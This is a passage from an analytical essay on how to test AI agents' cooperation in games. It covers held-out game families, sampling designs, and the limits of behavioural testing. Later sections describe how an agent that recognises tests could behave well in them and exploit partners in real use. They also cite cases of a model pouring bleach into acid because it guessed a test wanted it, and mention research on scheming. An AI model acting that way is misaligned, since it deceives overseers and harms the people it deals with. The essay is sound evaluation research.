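| Two independent sources | 5.1 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |

A disguise that the agent has seen through resembles Claveau's biased source, because it produces cooperation every time. His model therefore probably fits most flaws in a game's design better than Bovens and Hartmann's does. Even he found exceptions to the thesis when sources are partly independent, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes allowed reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to vary in their answers, which is closer to how language models behave. The thesis still failed in their model, but under a smaller range of conditions.

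Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish variety in the sources from variety in what the sources report on. In games, scoring one family in two ways varies the sources, while scoring two families varies what they report on. They found that reports on different things can confirm a claim less than reports on the same thing, even when the sources are probably reliable.

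For example, suppose an auditor suspects that an agent exploits weaker partners. The agent does this in 10% of families if the suspicion is right and in 1% if it is wrong. Each scorer is 80% likely to be reliable. An unreliable scorer either always reports exploitation or never does, with equal probability. By Claveau and Grenier's formulas, reports of exploitation from two independent scorers on the same family give odds of 5 to 1 that the suspicion is right. Two such reports on different families give only 2.8 to 1. A single report of such a rare behavior is more likely than not to be a false alarm, and a second scorer on the same family can check it. The auditor should therefore confirm a surprising failure with a second scorer before treating a report from another family as part of a pattern.

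A second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis, as Bovens and Hartmann showed for a single instrument that tests two of the hypothesis's consequences. Suppose a scoring method has a 20% chance of working and otherwise passes 90% of agents whatever they do. The hypothesis predicts a real pass in half of the hard families, and its rival predicts one in a fifth of them. One reported pass moves the odds from even to 1.08 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis, but a pass in a second family lowers them to 1.06 to 1, because it is mainly evidence that the method passes most agents regardless of what they do.

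Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. The philosopher Paul Horwich's approach, in which varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival hypotheses, is closer to the calculation with the farmers' story. Landes writes in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* that this approach vindicates the thesis, but only within a relatively narrow domain.

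These exceptions apply to comparisons between positive reports that the tester already has. A tester choosing the next game also has to consider how likely each result is and what a failure would reveal. A new family may therefore be the better choice, even when a pass in it would confirm the claim slightly less than another pass in an old family.

### When is a held-out family new?

A held-out family and the other families may all have the feature that a rival explanation relies on, depending on how the tester groups the games.

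Testers can group games by how each player ranks the outcomes. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, if there are no ties. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 games, or 144 if we ignore the labels on the actions. Robinson and Goforth's table of these games treats two games as neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks for one player turns one into the other. The prisoner's dilemma is two swaps from the stag hunt, one for each player. Counting swaps gives the tester an objective measure of distance between games, but it leaves out payoff size and repeated play, and games with more players or actions don't fit in the table.

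The tester could instead group games by story, such as a police interrogation or a fishing agreement, or by the skill they require, such as negotiation. Each grouping tests a different rival:

| The tester holds out | Still present in the other families | Rival that the test can count against |
|---|---|---|
| A payoff order | The stories and the wording | The agent has a habit that suits only the tested incentives |
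| A story | The payoff orders | The agent reacts to familiar settings or words |
| A skill | Possibly both | The agent behaves well only where it doesn't need that skill |

Games are hardest to group by skill because someone has to judge which skills each game requires. If only one family requires a skill, as happened in the Concordia contest, the tester also can't separate the effect of that skill from the effects of the family's other features.

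Suppose a tester has 12 games, one for each combination of three payoff orders and four stories. Holding out one payoff order leaves eight games, which still include every story, and holding out one story leaves nine, which still include every payoff order. To predict a game whose payoff order and story are both new, the tester can use only the six games that have a different payoff order and a different story. Most suites are too small for testers to hold out several features at once, so the tester has to decide which rival explanation matters most.

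A family can also be new because familiar features have a different effect in it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift, and use diversity shift for features that appear in only one of the two sets. With p(z) and q(z) as the shares of feature z in the training and test sets, the two measures are, for features that take separate values,

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over features found in only one set,

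correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over features found in both.

The inner sum is over the possible results y. Suppose half the training games call the other player a "partner" and half a "rival", while half the held-out games use "partner" and half use "robot". The words "rival" and "robot" each appear in only one set, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the agent cooperates with partners 90% of the time in the training games and 50% in the held-out games, the correlation shift is ½ × 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2.

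Ye and colleagues compared learning methods on two groups of image data sets, each dominated by one of the two kinds of shift. Most methods designed to handle new data beat ordinary training on at most one group. Showing that a predictor works on new wording is therefore little evidence that it would work if familiar wording came with different behaviour.

### Related families in the training data

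Holding out a family is a weaker test if close relatives of that family remain in the training data. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) used features of AI agents' recorded runs, such as the number of steps and which steps used the same files, to predict whether the agents had failed at their tasks. He grouped six collections of runs into coding, database and web tasks. The predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

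| Collection tested | Other runs from it in training | Whole collection held out | Whole task family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.804 | 0.590 | 0.343 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.633 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| tau-bench (database) | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.518 |
| tau2-bench (database) | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.548 |

The web family had only one collection, so holding out the family was the same as holding out that collection. A tester who held out only SWE-Gym would have reported modest success, but the score on SWE-Gym fell below chance when no coding runs remained in training. The pattern learned from other tasks therefore tended to give wrong predictions for SWE-Gym.

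Removing the other coding collections also cut the training data from 2,738 runs to 1,538, and Zhao notes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having less data from that of having less related data. A tester could separate them by also training on 1,538 runs drawn at random from all five remaining collections.

OpenHands scored almost the same in all three tests. A game family with a new name can still fall within the range of the training data on the features that matter. A tester can check for this by measuring each held-out game's distance from the nearest training game, then reporting errors separately for near and distant games.

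In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier scored 0.996 on the same scale when its training data included other prompts from the test sources, and 0.912 when he held out whole data sets. Across classifiers built on four language models, the score fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts barely changed the score, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

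Game suites can have the same weakness. If all the stag hunts come from one generator and the agent nearly always cooperates in them, a predictor could learn to associate that generator's layout with cooperation. It would do well on random splits but might fail on a stag hunt that someone else wrote. Fomin warns that even holding out whole data sets understates the problem when their creators used similar methods, so a tester should hold out at least some game families written by other people.

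A study of the internal states of small language models also suggests that broader changes are harder. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that their description of those states held up best for new operations within known task families, less well for new combinations and new prompt templates, and worst for a new task family.

### Choosing an agent by its held-out results

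A developer who uses held-out families to choose among versions of an agent will tend to overestimate how well the chosen version performs. Suppose ten versions all have a true cooperation rate of 80% in the held-out games, and the developer tests each in 64 independent episodes. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 88% on average, although that version is no better than the others. With 50 versions, the highest will be about 91%.

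*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney and colleagues, 2020) examines a benchmark for answering questions about images. Its designers made common answers to a type of question in training rare in the test, so a type usually answered "yes" in training would usually be answered "no" in the test. The benchmark had no separate data for choosing between models, so most researchers used the test set. Many methods also exploited the reversal, either deliberately or because the researchers had selected whatever scored best. Teney and colleagues showed that even random answers could beat the best published methods on some types of question.

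A developer who knows that the held-out games reverse the usual incentives could make the same mistake by training an agent to do the opposite of what worked before. Teney and colleagues also criticise retraining a method before checking it on ordinary data, because the two results then come from different models. A developer should run the same version of an agent on familiar and held-out games.

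To avoid these problems, a developer with 20 families could build the agent on 12, use four to choose between versions and keep the last four for a single final test. The final claim then rests on only four families, which weakens it. If the agent fails in one of them and the developer fixes the agent, that family becomes part of development, and the developer needs a new one to test the fix.

### Four ways of choosing games

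A tester can draw games at random from the target population, spread them evenly over the features, pick typical examples or search for failures. Take the agent that cooperates in 99% of two-player games and 60% of larger ones, in a population where nine games in ten have two players. Its true average is 95%. With 100 games, the tester can expect these results:

| Choice of games | Two-player games | Larger games | Cooperation before weighting | Standard error for larger games |
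|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 10 | 95% | 15 points |
| Evenly spread | 50 | 50 | 80% | 7 points |
| Typical | 100 | 0 | 99% | no data |

A random sample of games supports a claim about the agent's average behavior across the target population, even if the tester doesn't know which features matter. But rare kinds of game contribute little data, and the tester needs some way to draw from the target population, such as a log of games in real use.

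Evenly spread games are better for learning how behaviour depends on each feature, and for predicting new combinations. Their raw average of 80% isn't an estimate for the population, but a tester who knows each kind of game's share of the population can correct it by weighting the results by those shares. In this example, the corrected average is more precise than the random sample's, with a standard error of 1.4 points compared with 2.2. But if the tester has the shares wrong, the corrected average will be wrong too.

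Typical games can show that the agent is able to behave as claimed in a standard case, and they make the results easy to compare with earlier studies. They are a poor basis for claims about anything else. The games experts consider typical are often the famous ones, which are also the most likely to appear in a language model's training data.

A search for failures can refute a claim that the agent never defects, and can show what the failures have in common. An agent that defects in one game in 1,000 would probably pass 200 random games, but a search that raises the rate to one in 20 among the games it tries would almost certainly find a failure in 200. But the share of searched games that fail doesn't estimate the rate in real use, because the search selects for failures. If the search finds none, that supports a worst-case claim only to the extent that the search could have found the failures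 that exist.

A tester can combine these methods, as Alsobay and colleagues did when they fitted a model to evenly spread conditions and checked it on randomly drawn ones. A tester of an AI agent could also search the regions where two plausible accounts of the agent's behavior differ most.

### Many settings run once

The tester also has to decide how often to run each setting. Suppose that 5% of settings always make the agent defect, and the tester has time for 300 runs. Ten random settings with 30 runs each have only a 40% chance of including one that causes defection. With 300 random settings run once each, the tester can expect about 15 defections and is almost certain to see at least one.

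Running each setting once also gives a more precise average when settings differ, for the same reason that more families are better than more episodes. A statistical model can still estimate the effect of each feature, as in a factorial design. Repeating a setting is better if the claim is about that setting, or if the tester needs to know how often the agent fails there by chance.

A tester who runs each setting once can't tell whether 5% of settings always fail or every setting has a 5% chance of failing, since both would produce about 15 failures in 300 runs. Running each of those 15 settings ten more times would help the tester find out. If the settings cause the failures, all 150 new runs should fail, but if the failures are random, only about seven or eight should.

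## Why could an agent that recognises tests pass any fixed suite?

Held-out families, factorial designs and covering arrays all vary the features of a game, but every run is a test, so the factor "test or real use" has only one level in the tester's data. An agent that can recognise tests could behave well in them and badly in real use. It would then pass any fixed suite, meaning a finite set of tests that the tester chooses without regard to the agent's answers and reuses.

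### Two agents with the same record

Imagine a steady agent, which cooperates with its partners everywhere, and a divergent agent, which behaves identically in every test but exploits its partners in real use. A tester who runs one of them through the suite can't work out which it is:

1. In every test, both agents choose each move with the same probability.
2. Every possible record of the suite is therefore equally likely from either agent.
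3. By Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds between them by P(record | steady) / P(record | divergent) = 1.
4. Scores, judges' verdicts and statistical tests depend only on the record, so they can't favour either agent.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) compares clean and tampered versions of a deployed AI system. If both versions give the same outputs on the test inputs, even the best judge can't tell them apart better than chance, however many samples it sees. If their output probabilities differ by ε on average, a judge that sees N tests is at most Nε more likely to flag the tampered version than the clean one. For ε = 1/10,000 and a thousand tests, that is at most 10 percentage points.

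Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the argument as a theorem. It assumes that the tester observes only finitely many interactions, that an agent's behaviour can depend on cues that it is in a test, and that there are two possible agents that behave the same in the tests but differently elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless. A defection in a test is still evidence against the steady agent, and a clean record still rules out agents that would have failed.

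### Why recognising tests makes the rival more plausible

The argument holds for any agent, including one that knows nothing about tests. An agent could cooperate in the developer's 200 games and defect in all others for no reason, just as emeralds could be "grue". We normally dismiss this possibility as contrived, because nothing in training would lead an agent to change its behaviour exactly where one developer's suite ends.

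If the agent can recognise tests, the rival explanation can be a short rule: the agent cooperates when tested. That rule would explain a pass on any suite the tester chooses, including one not yet written. An agent whose goals conflict with the developer's would also have a reason to follow the rule, because passing the tests gets it deployed and it can then gain more by defecting.

A matching record leaves the odds unchanged, so the tester's conclusion depends on the odds before the test. Suppose a tester considers the contrived rival 1,000 times less likely than the steady agent, but the rival that recognises tests only 20 times less likely. After a clean record, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 and 20 to 1 in the steady agent's favour. Both figures are invented, and a tester would have to base real ones on how the developer trained the agent.

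Simplicity is still some reason to favour the steady agent, because "cooperate" is a shorter rule than "cooperate when tested". The divergent agent also has to recognise tests reliably to pass them all. If it recognises each test with 99% probability and defects whenever it doesn't, it passes 200 independent tests only 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13% of the time. A clean record then raises the odds in favour of the steady agent by a factor of about 7.5. If the divergent agent defected less readily when unsure, it would pass more often, and a clean record would be weaker evidence against it.

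An agent can also depend on test cues without having any strategy. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with invented agents that cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use have them. One agent is fragile because it needs the guardrails to find its way. Another has a different goal and takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. Both pass every test, as does an agent that always avoids lava, so the test results can't be used to tell the three apart.

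### How large can the gap be?

The gap between behaviour in tests and in use can't exceed the difference between what the agent encounters in each. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in tests and Q(x) its probability in use. An input includes the rules and payoffs of the game, and every cue the agent could respond to, such as the wording, the available tools and the earlier messages. The total variation distance between P and Q is

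d = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if tests and use have the same inputs with the same frequencies, and 1 if they have no input in common. For behaviour scored from 0 to 1,

|average score in tests − average score in use| ≤ d.

*MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning architecture, proves the same inequality for losses with any upper limit. The inequality holds because an agent's expected score s(x) on input x is the same wherever it meets x, so the gap is the sum of [P(x) − Q(x)] · s(x) over all inputs. This sum reaches its maximum, d, when the agent scores 1 on every input that is more common in tests and 0 on the rest. In a repeated game, x must also include how the other players would respond, because later messages depend on the agent's own moves.

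In the lava example, if the layouts are otherwise alike, d = ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. An agent with a perfect test score could therefore fail in up to half of the layouts in use, and one that fails whenever the guardrails are missing would fail in exactly half.

The distance limits the gap but doesn't estimate it. An agent that ignores every cue has no gap even when d is 1.

The density ratio, which earlier measured the mismatch between tested and untested families, sometimes gives a tighter limit. Suppose 10% of test prompts and 80% of real prompts lack a payoff table, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.7, which on its own would allow a cooperation rate of 98% in tests to fall to 28% in use. But no input is more than eight times as common in use as in tests, so the defection rate can rise from 2% to at most 16%, which keeps cooperation at 84% or higher. As with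 families, the density ratio gives no limit if real use contains a cue that never appears in the tests.

Santos-Grueiro gives another limit, based on information. If the cues carry I nats of information (the unit based on natural logarithms) about whether the agent is in a test, its distributions of actions in tests and in use can differ by at most √(2I). The guardrails carry about 0.216 nats, so the limit is 0.66. This is looser than the limit of 0.5, but both fall to zero if the cues reveal nothing. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes such cues as information leakage, which suggests that a tester should look for leaks and close them.

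### Guessing whether an input is a test

The distance also measures how well the best possible guesser could tell tests from real use. A guesser's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often it is right about tests and how often it is right about real inputs. The best guesser says "test" for every input that is more common in tests. If those inputs make up a share p of the tests and q of real use, its balanced accuracy is

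½[p + (1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2 = (1 + d)/2.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves the equivalent result that the best guesser is wrong with probability (1 − d)/2 when tests and real inputs are equally common. In the lava example, guessing "test" whenever there are guardrails is right for every test and for half of real use, so its balanced accuracy is 75%.

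| Distance | Best possible balanced accuracy | Lowest cooperation in use if the rate in tests is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 8% |

Even if the best guesser is only 5 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss at telling tests from use, an agent's cooperation rate could be 10 points lower in use than in tests.

If a guesser has balanced accuracy b, the distance is at least 2b − 1, so 80% accuracy means a distance of at least 0.6. If a guesser is only 50% accurate, the distance could still be large, because a better guesser might notice a cue that this one missed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the distance by sorting tasks into fixed categories and comparing how common each category is in testing and in use. This method misses differences within a category. If a tester sorts games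 by payoffs and opponents, and the mix is the same in testing and in use, the estimate is zero. But the true distance could be close to 1 if one template produced every test prompt and customers wrote the real ones.

The tester could ask the agent to guess whether it is being tested. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the principle that an agent must respond in the same way to two inputs it can't tell apart. If the agent can't distinguish tests from use, its behaviour in tests carries over to use, even if a better guesser could tell them apart. But Mahran also shows that behaviour can prove that an agent distinguishes two inputs but not that it fails to, because an agent that notices a difference can answer as if it hadn't. A wrong guess from the agent is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognise tests.

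A long game can also reveal more than a single message. If each message has a distance of 0.1 and messages are independent, the distance for 20 messages can be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. A tester who checks only the opening prompts could seriously underestimate how recognisable the whole game is.

### Conditions that rarely occur in tests

Srivastava studied black-box evaluation, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. He considered a model that behaves safely unless a triggering condition is present, where that condition is rarer in tests than in use. The model needn't be strategic for this to happen. In one of his examples, the makers of a self-driving car test it on data with hardly any snow and sell it to someone who lives where it always snows.

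Random tests can miss a rare condition, just as they can miss rare defections. If the condition appears in 1 in 10,000 tests, 5,000 tests have a 61% chance of never including it. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately tests can estimate the failure rate in use. Suppose the condition appears in half of real games and always causes failure there. The safe model then fails in 0% of real games and the unsafe model in 50%, but their test records are identical if all 5,000 tests miss the condition. By his formula, any method of estimating the failure rate from the tests is wrong by at least 8 percentage points on average for one of the two models. A direct calculation for this example raises that minimum to 19 points. A tester can achieve this minimum by estimating 19% after a clean record and 50% after any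 failure.

His result is much weaker for testers who choose each test based on earlier answers. It applies when the triggering inputs are scattered so that no strategy finds them faster than chance. On average, those inputs are then just as rare in use as in tests, so the possible error is tiny. He also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models could behave unsafely in use in ways that no efficient black-box tester would detect.

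These are worst-case results about models that could exist, and they don't show that training tends to produce such models. A tester who thinks of snow can test in snow, just as a covering array forces chosen combinations to appear. The limits matter most for conditions that nobody has thought of or that tests can't include. Tests can't include the condition "this is not a test", however many are run, because it is never true during a test.

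### Forecasters who know nothing

Statisticians and economists have studied a related problem, in which a forecaster who knows nothing tries to pass a test of expertise. A forecaster passes one common test, calibration, if it rains on about 30% of the days when they predicted a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. If it rains on half of all days, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

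In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved the much stronger result that a forecaster who chooses predictions partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, as *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains. Sandroni extended this in 2003 from calibration to a broad class of finite tests. If a fully informed forecaster passes a test at least 99% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 99% as we like.

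The proof uses a game in which nature chooses the process and the forecaster chooses what to predict. If the forecaster knew nature's choice, reporting it would pass the test 99% of the time. A minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who can randomise does almost as well without knowing nature's choice. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't provide one.

Sandroni's result covers tests that use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) examines two of that result's assumptions, that the data are finite and that the tester knows nothing about the process. In the table, "exchangeable" means that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their joint probability.

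| What the tester knows about the process | Finite data | Infinite data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An ignorant forecaster can pass | An ignorant forecaster can pass |
| It is exchangeable | An ignorant forecaster can pass | At least one test escapes the result |

Olszewski and Sandroni found another way around this problem. Their test requires the forecaster to give a complete theory in advance, including what they would predict after events that never happen. A true theory passes with probability 1, but for every random strategy an ignorant forecaster might use, there are sequences of outcomes on which it is certain to fail. They don't claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail, because those sequences may be improbable.

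A tester can also make a test harder to game by restricting what the expert may claim. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that an ignorant expert can pass any test that reliably passes informed experts if the expert may announce any opinion that meets a standard set of axioms for rational choice. If the expert may announce only opinions that would come to agree with other compatible opinions given enough data, there is such a test that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass. The counterpart for AI agents would be knowledge of their training that makes some dispositions implausible before any test.

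In both problems, the wrong kind of candidate may also pass a test that the right kind reliably passes. But the theorems don't prove anything about an agent's dispositions. The result is surprising for a forecaster because it has to match outcomes that nature controls, whereas an agent controls its own moves, so a capable one can unsurprisingly cooperate when it chooses to. A forecaster is also tested all the time, while the problem with agents is how they behave when the tests stop.

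Olszewski and Sandroni's solution is also hard to apply to AI agents. A tester can ask an agent what it would do in games that nobody runs, but the answer is itself behaviour in a test. Unlike the tester of a forecaster, though, the tester of an AI agent can run identical copies of it on as many inputs as they like.

### The Volkswagen test cycle

Car makers have exploited a predictable test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the emissions controls on fully only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

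Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* points out that the conditions of such tests are easy to predict. It also reports that seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines paid more than a billion dollars in 1998 to settle very similar charges. Regulators therefore knew about this kind of cheating more than a decade before the first of the Volkswagen cars, from model year 2009, passed their tests.

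The discovery came from measurements on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation and found high emissions in both older and newer models. In September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks.

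US law calls such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to any AI system that meets three conditions. Some property of the input differs between tests and use, the system's behaviour changes with that property without anyone disclosing it, and the change improves the test score. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers behaviour that emerges from training as well as behaviour that someone built in. Built-in behaviour may be easier to prove. Investigators could look for the software that Volkswagen's engineers had written, but a trained model may contain no separate piece of code that does the same job.

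### Secret tests, random tests and tests from real use

Keeping the test games secret stops a developer from tuning an agent on them and keeps them out of its training data. But an agent can recognise a test without having seen that particular game before, just as a student can recognise an exam without knowing the questions. Secrecy doesn't prevent this if the prompts still look like tests, so the tester gains more by hiding the fact that the agent is being tested.

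The work on forecasters suggests that secrecy can help in another way. Olszewski and Sandroni note that an ignorant forecaster can pass any one test of Sandroni's kind, but no single strategy works against all of them. However, if the tester draws the test at random and the forecaster knows the odds of each test being drawn, a single strategy is again likely to pass.

Random tests for agents have a similar weakness. Generating a new game for every run prevents the agent from memorising answers, and a large sample measures its average behaviour precisely. However, that average applies to games from the generator, and the agent's behaviour in real use can still differ from it by as much as real use differs from those games. Choosing each test based on the agent's last answer can find failures faster, but an agent that recognises tests could recognise these too.

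Drawing tests from real use addresses the problem most directly. If the tests have the same inputs as real use, with the same frequencies and all the same cues, the distance is zero and ordinary sampling theory applies. Reducing the distance without eliminating it also helps. With a distance of 0.05, an agent that cooperates in 98% of tests will cooperate in at least 93% of real games.

One way to do this is to replay recorded games. The opening message can be an exact copy, but once the agent makes a move that isn't in the recording, the tester has to invent the other player's reply. If each invented reply is at a distance of 0.02 from a real one and the replies are independent, the distance after ten replies can reach 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. Tools that send money or messages also need simulated replacements, and the agent may notice the difference.

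The tester could instead observe the agent in live use, as the researchers did with the cars. The same bound applies to observed games as to tests, because they are a fair sample only if the agent can't tell them from unobserved ones. Rare failures still take many games to find, and in live use each failure can harm a real customer. The sample also covers only conditions that have already occurred. If an agent would exploit its partners only at stakes that no customer has yet given it, observing past games won't reveal that.

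## How far do current models recognise tests, and what can testers still conclude?

An agent can recognise a test without saying so or changing its behaviour. Researchers have measured recognition, statements of recognition and changes in behaviour under the name "evaluation awareness", but a model's result on one is a poor guide to its results on the others.

### Recognising a test when asked

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of chats and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test or real use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions published by users. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions that worked well on a fifth of the transcripts. One was whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. A transcript's score was the share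 of questions the model answered with "test".

The benchmark reports the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

The researchers didn't pair each test with a real conversation about the same task. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, so a model could score 0.60 just by answering "test" for every chat and "real" for every agent session. In a crossed design where six models each judged real-use transcripts by all six, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variance in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Li and colleagues developed a correction for the writer's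 effect, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.

These scores also set a minimum for the distance d between the two sets of transcripts, which limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. At any cut-off, the share of tests that a judge flags can exceed the share of real transcripts it flags by at most d. It follows that a score of A requires

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

For A = 0.89, d is at least 0.53. If test games were as easy to tell apart from games in use, a 98% cooperation rate in tests would be compatible with a rate of 45% in use. That doesn't mean any model behaves this way. The judges also read finished transcripts, whereas an agent chooses its moves before the game is over.

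Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which they didn't test.

### Saying so

The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*:

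| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Low counts are common in other studies too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models voiced awareness in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks to be very rare, and treats their frequency as a lower limit on awareness.

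Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open-weight models' answers with their internal activity. They recorded this activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair worded for a real user and the other for an AI evaluator, and used the average difference as a probe, a simple detector for that contrast. At the best of the layers in which models process text, the probe separated prompts in an honesty test from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7 in every model. But a judge model found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test. Across prompts, the probe's reading and the judge's rating barely correlated (below 0.19 in every model).

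The two sets of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, so the probe may have partly detected those differences. Heidari and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the pairs used to build the probe were matched in style.

For two of the models, both from the Olmo 3 family, the researchers repeated the measurements at four stages of training. The table shows the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness:

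| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After training on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate the prompts in the base models, and it did so better after the models had been trained on example answers. So even if the later stages of a model's training never mentioned tests, a developer can't assume that the model won't be able to recognise them.

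### Acting on it

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether six models carry out harmless-sounding instructions when the scene contains a hazard. In one task, an operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models faced each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models were also less likely to act unsafely when they wrote that they suspected a test.

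Part of that gap may come from the settings. Models voiced suspicion in 19% of episodes that needed a single answer, where their average unsafe rate was 21%. When they controlled the robot step by step, they voiced suspicion in 6% of episodes and their average unsafe rate was 43%. There were twice as many single-answer settings, so even if suspicion had no effect, these averages would give unsafe rates of about 24% with suspicion and 29% without it. DeepSeek's unsafe rate ranged from 2% in chat to 80% in the simulator, so the settings could explain more of its gap.

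Alt concludes that awareness of being tested doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek called the environment a simulated test in its reasoning, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the bleach into the acid. Similarly, an agent that suspects that a game is a test could defect because it expects the tester to reward scoring points.

Experiments that directly change models' awareness of being tested have given mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's finding that when researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it voice less of this awareness, it sometimes misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects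 on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

We found no study that measures evaluation awareness in social dilemmas or economic games, although some researchers disguise their games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between investing in "project green" and "project blue", to reduce bias towards appearing cooperative. But the prompt still describes the task as a two-player game and lists every payoff, and the models take a quiz on the rules before they play. Even models that didn't recognise the prisoner's dilemma could easily tell that they were in an experiment.

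### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. They tested the trained models on evaluations unlike those used in training, much as a tester holds out families of games. After the training, the models took fewer covert actions, which are actions hidden from the people they work for, but they also showed more awareness of being tested.

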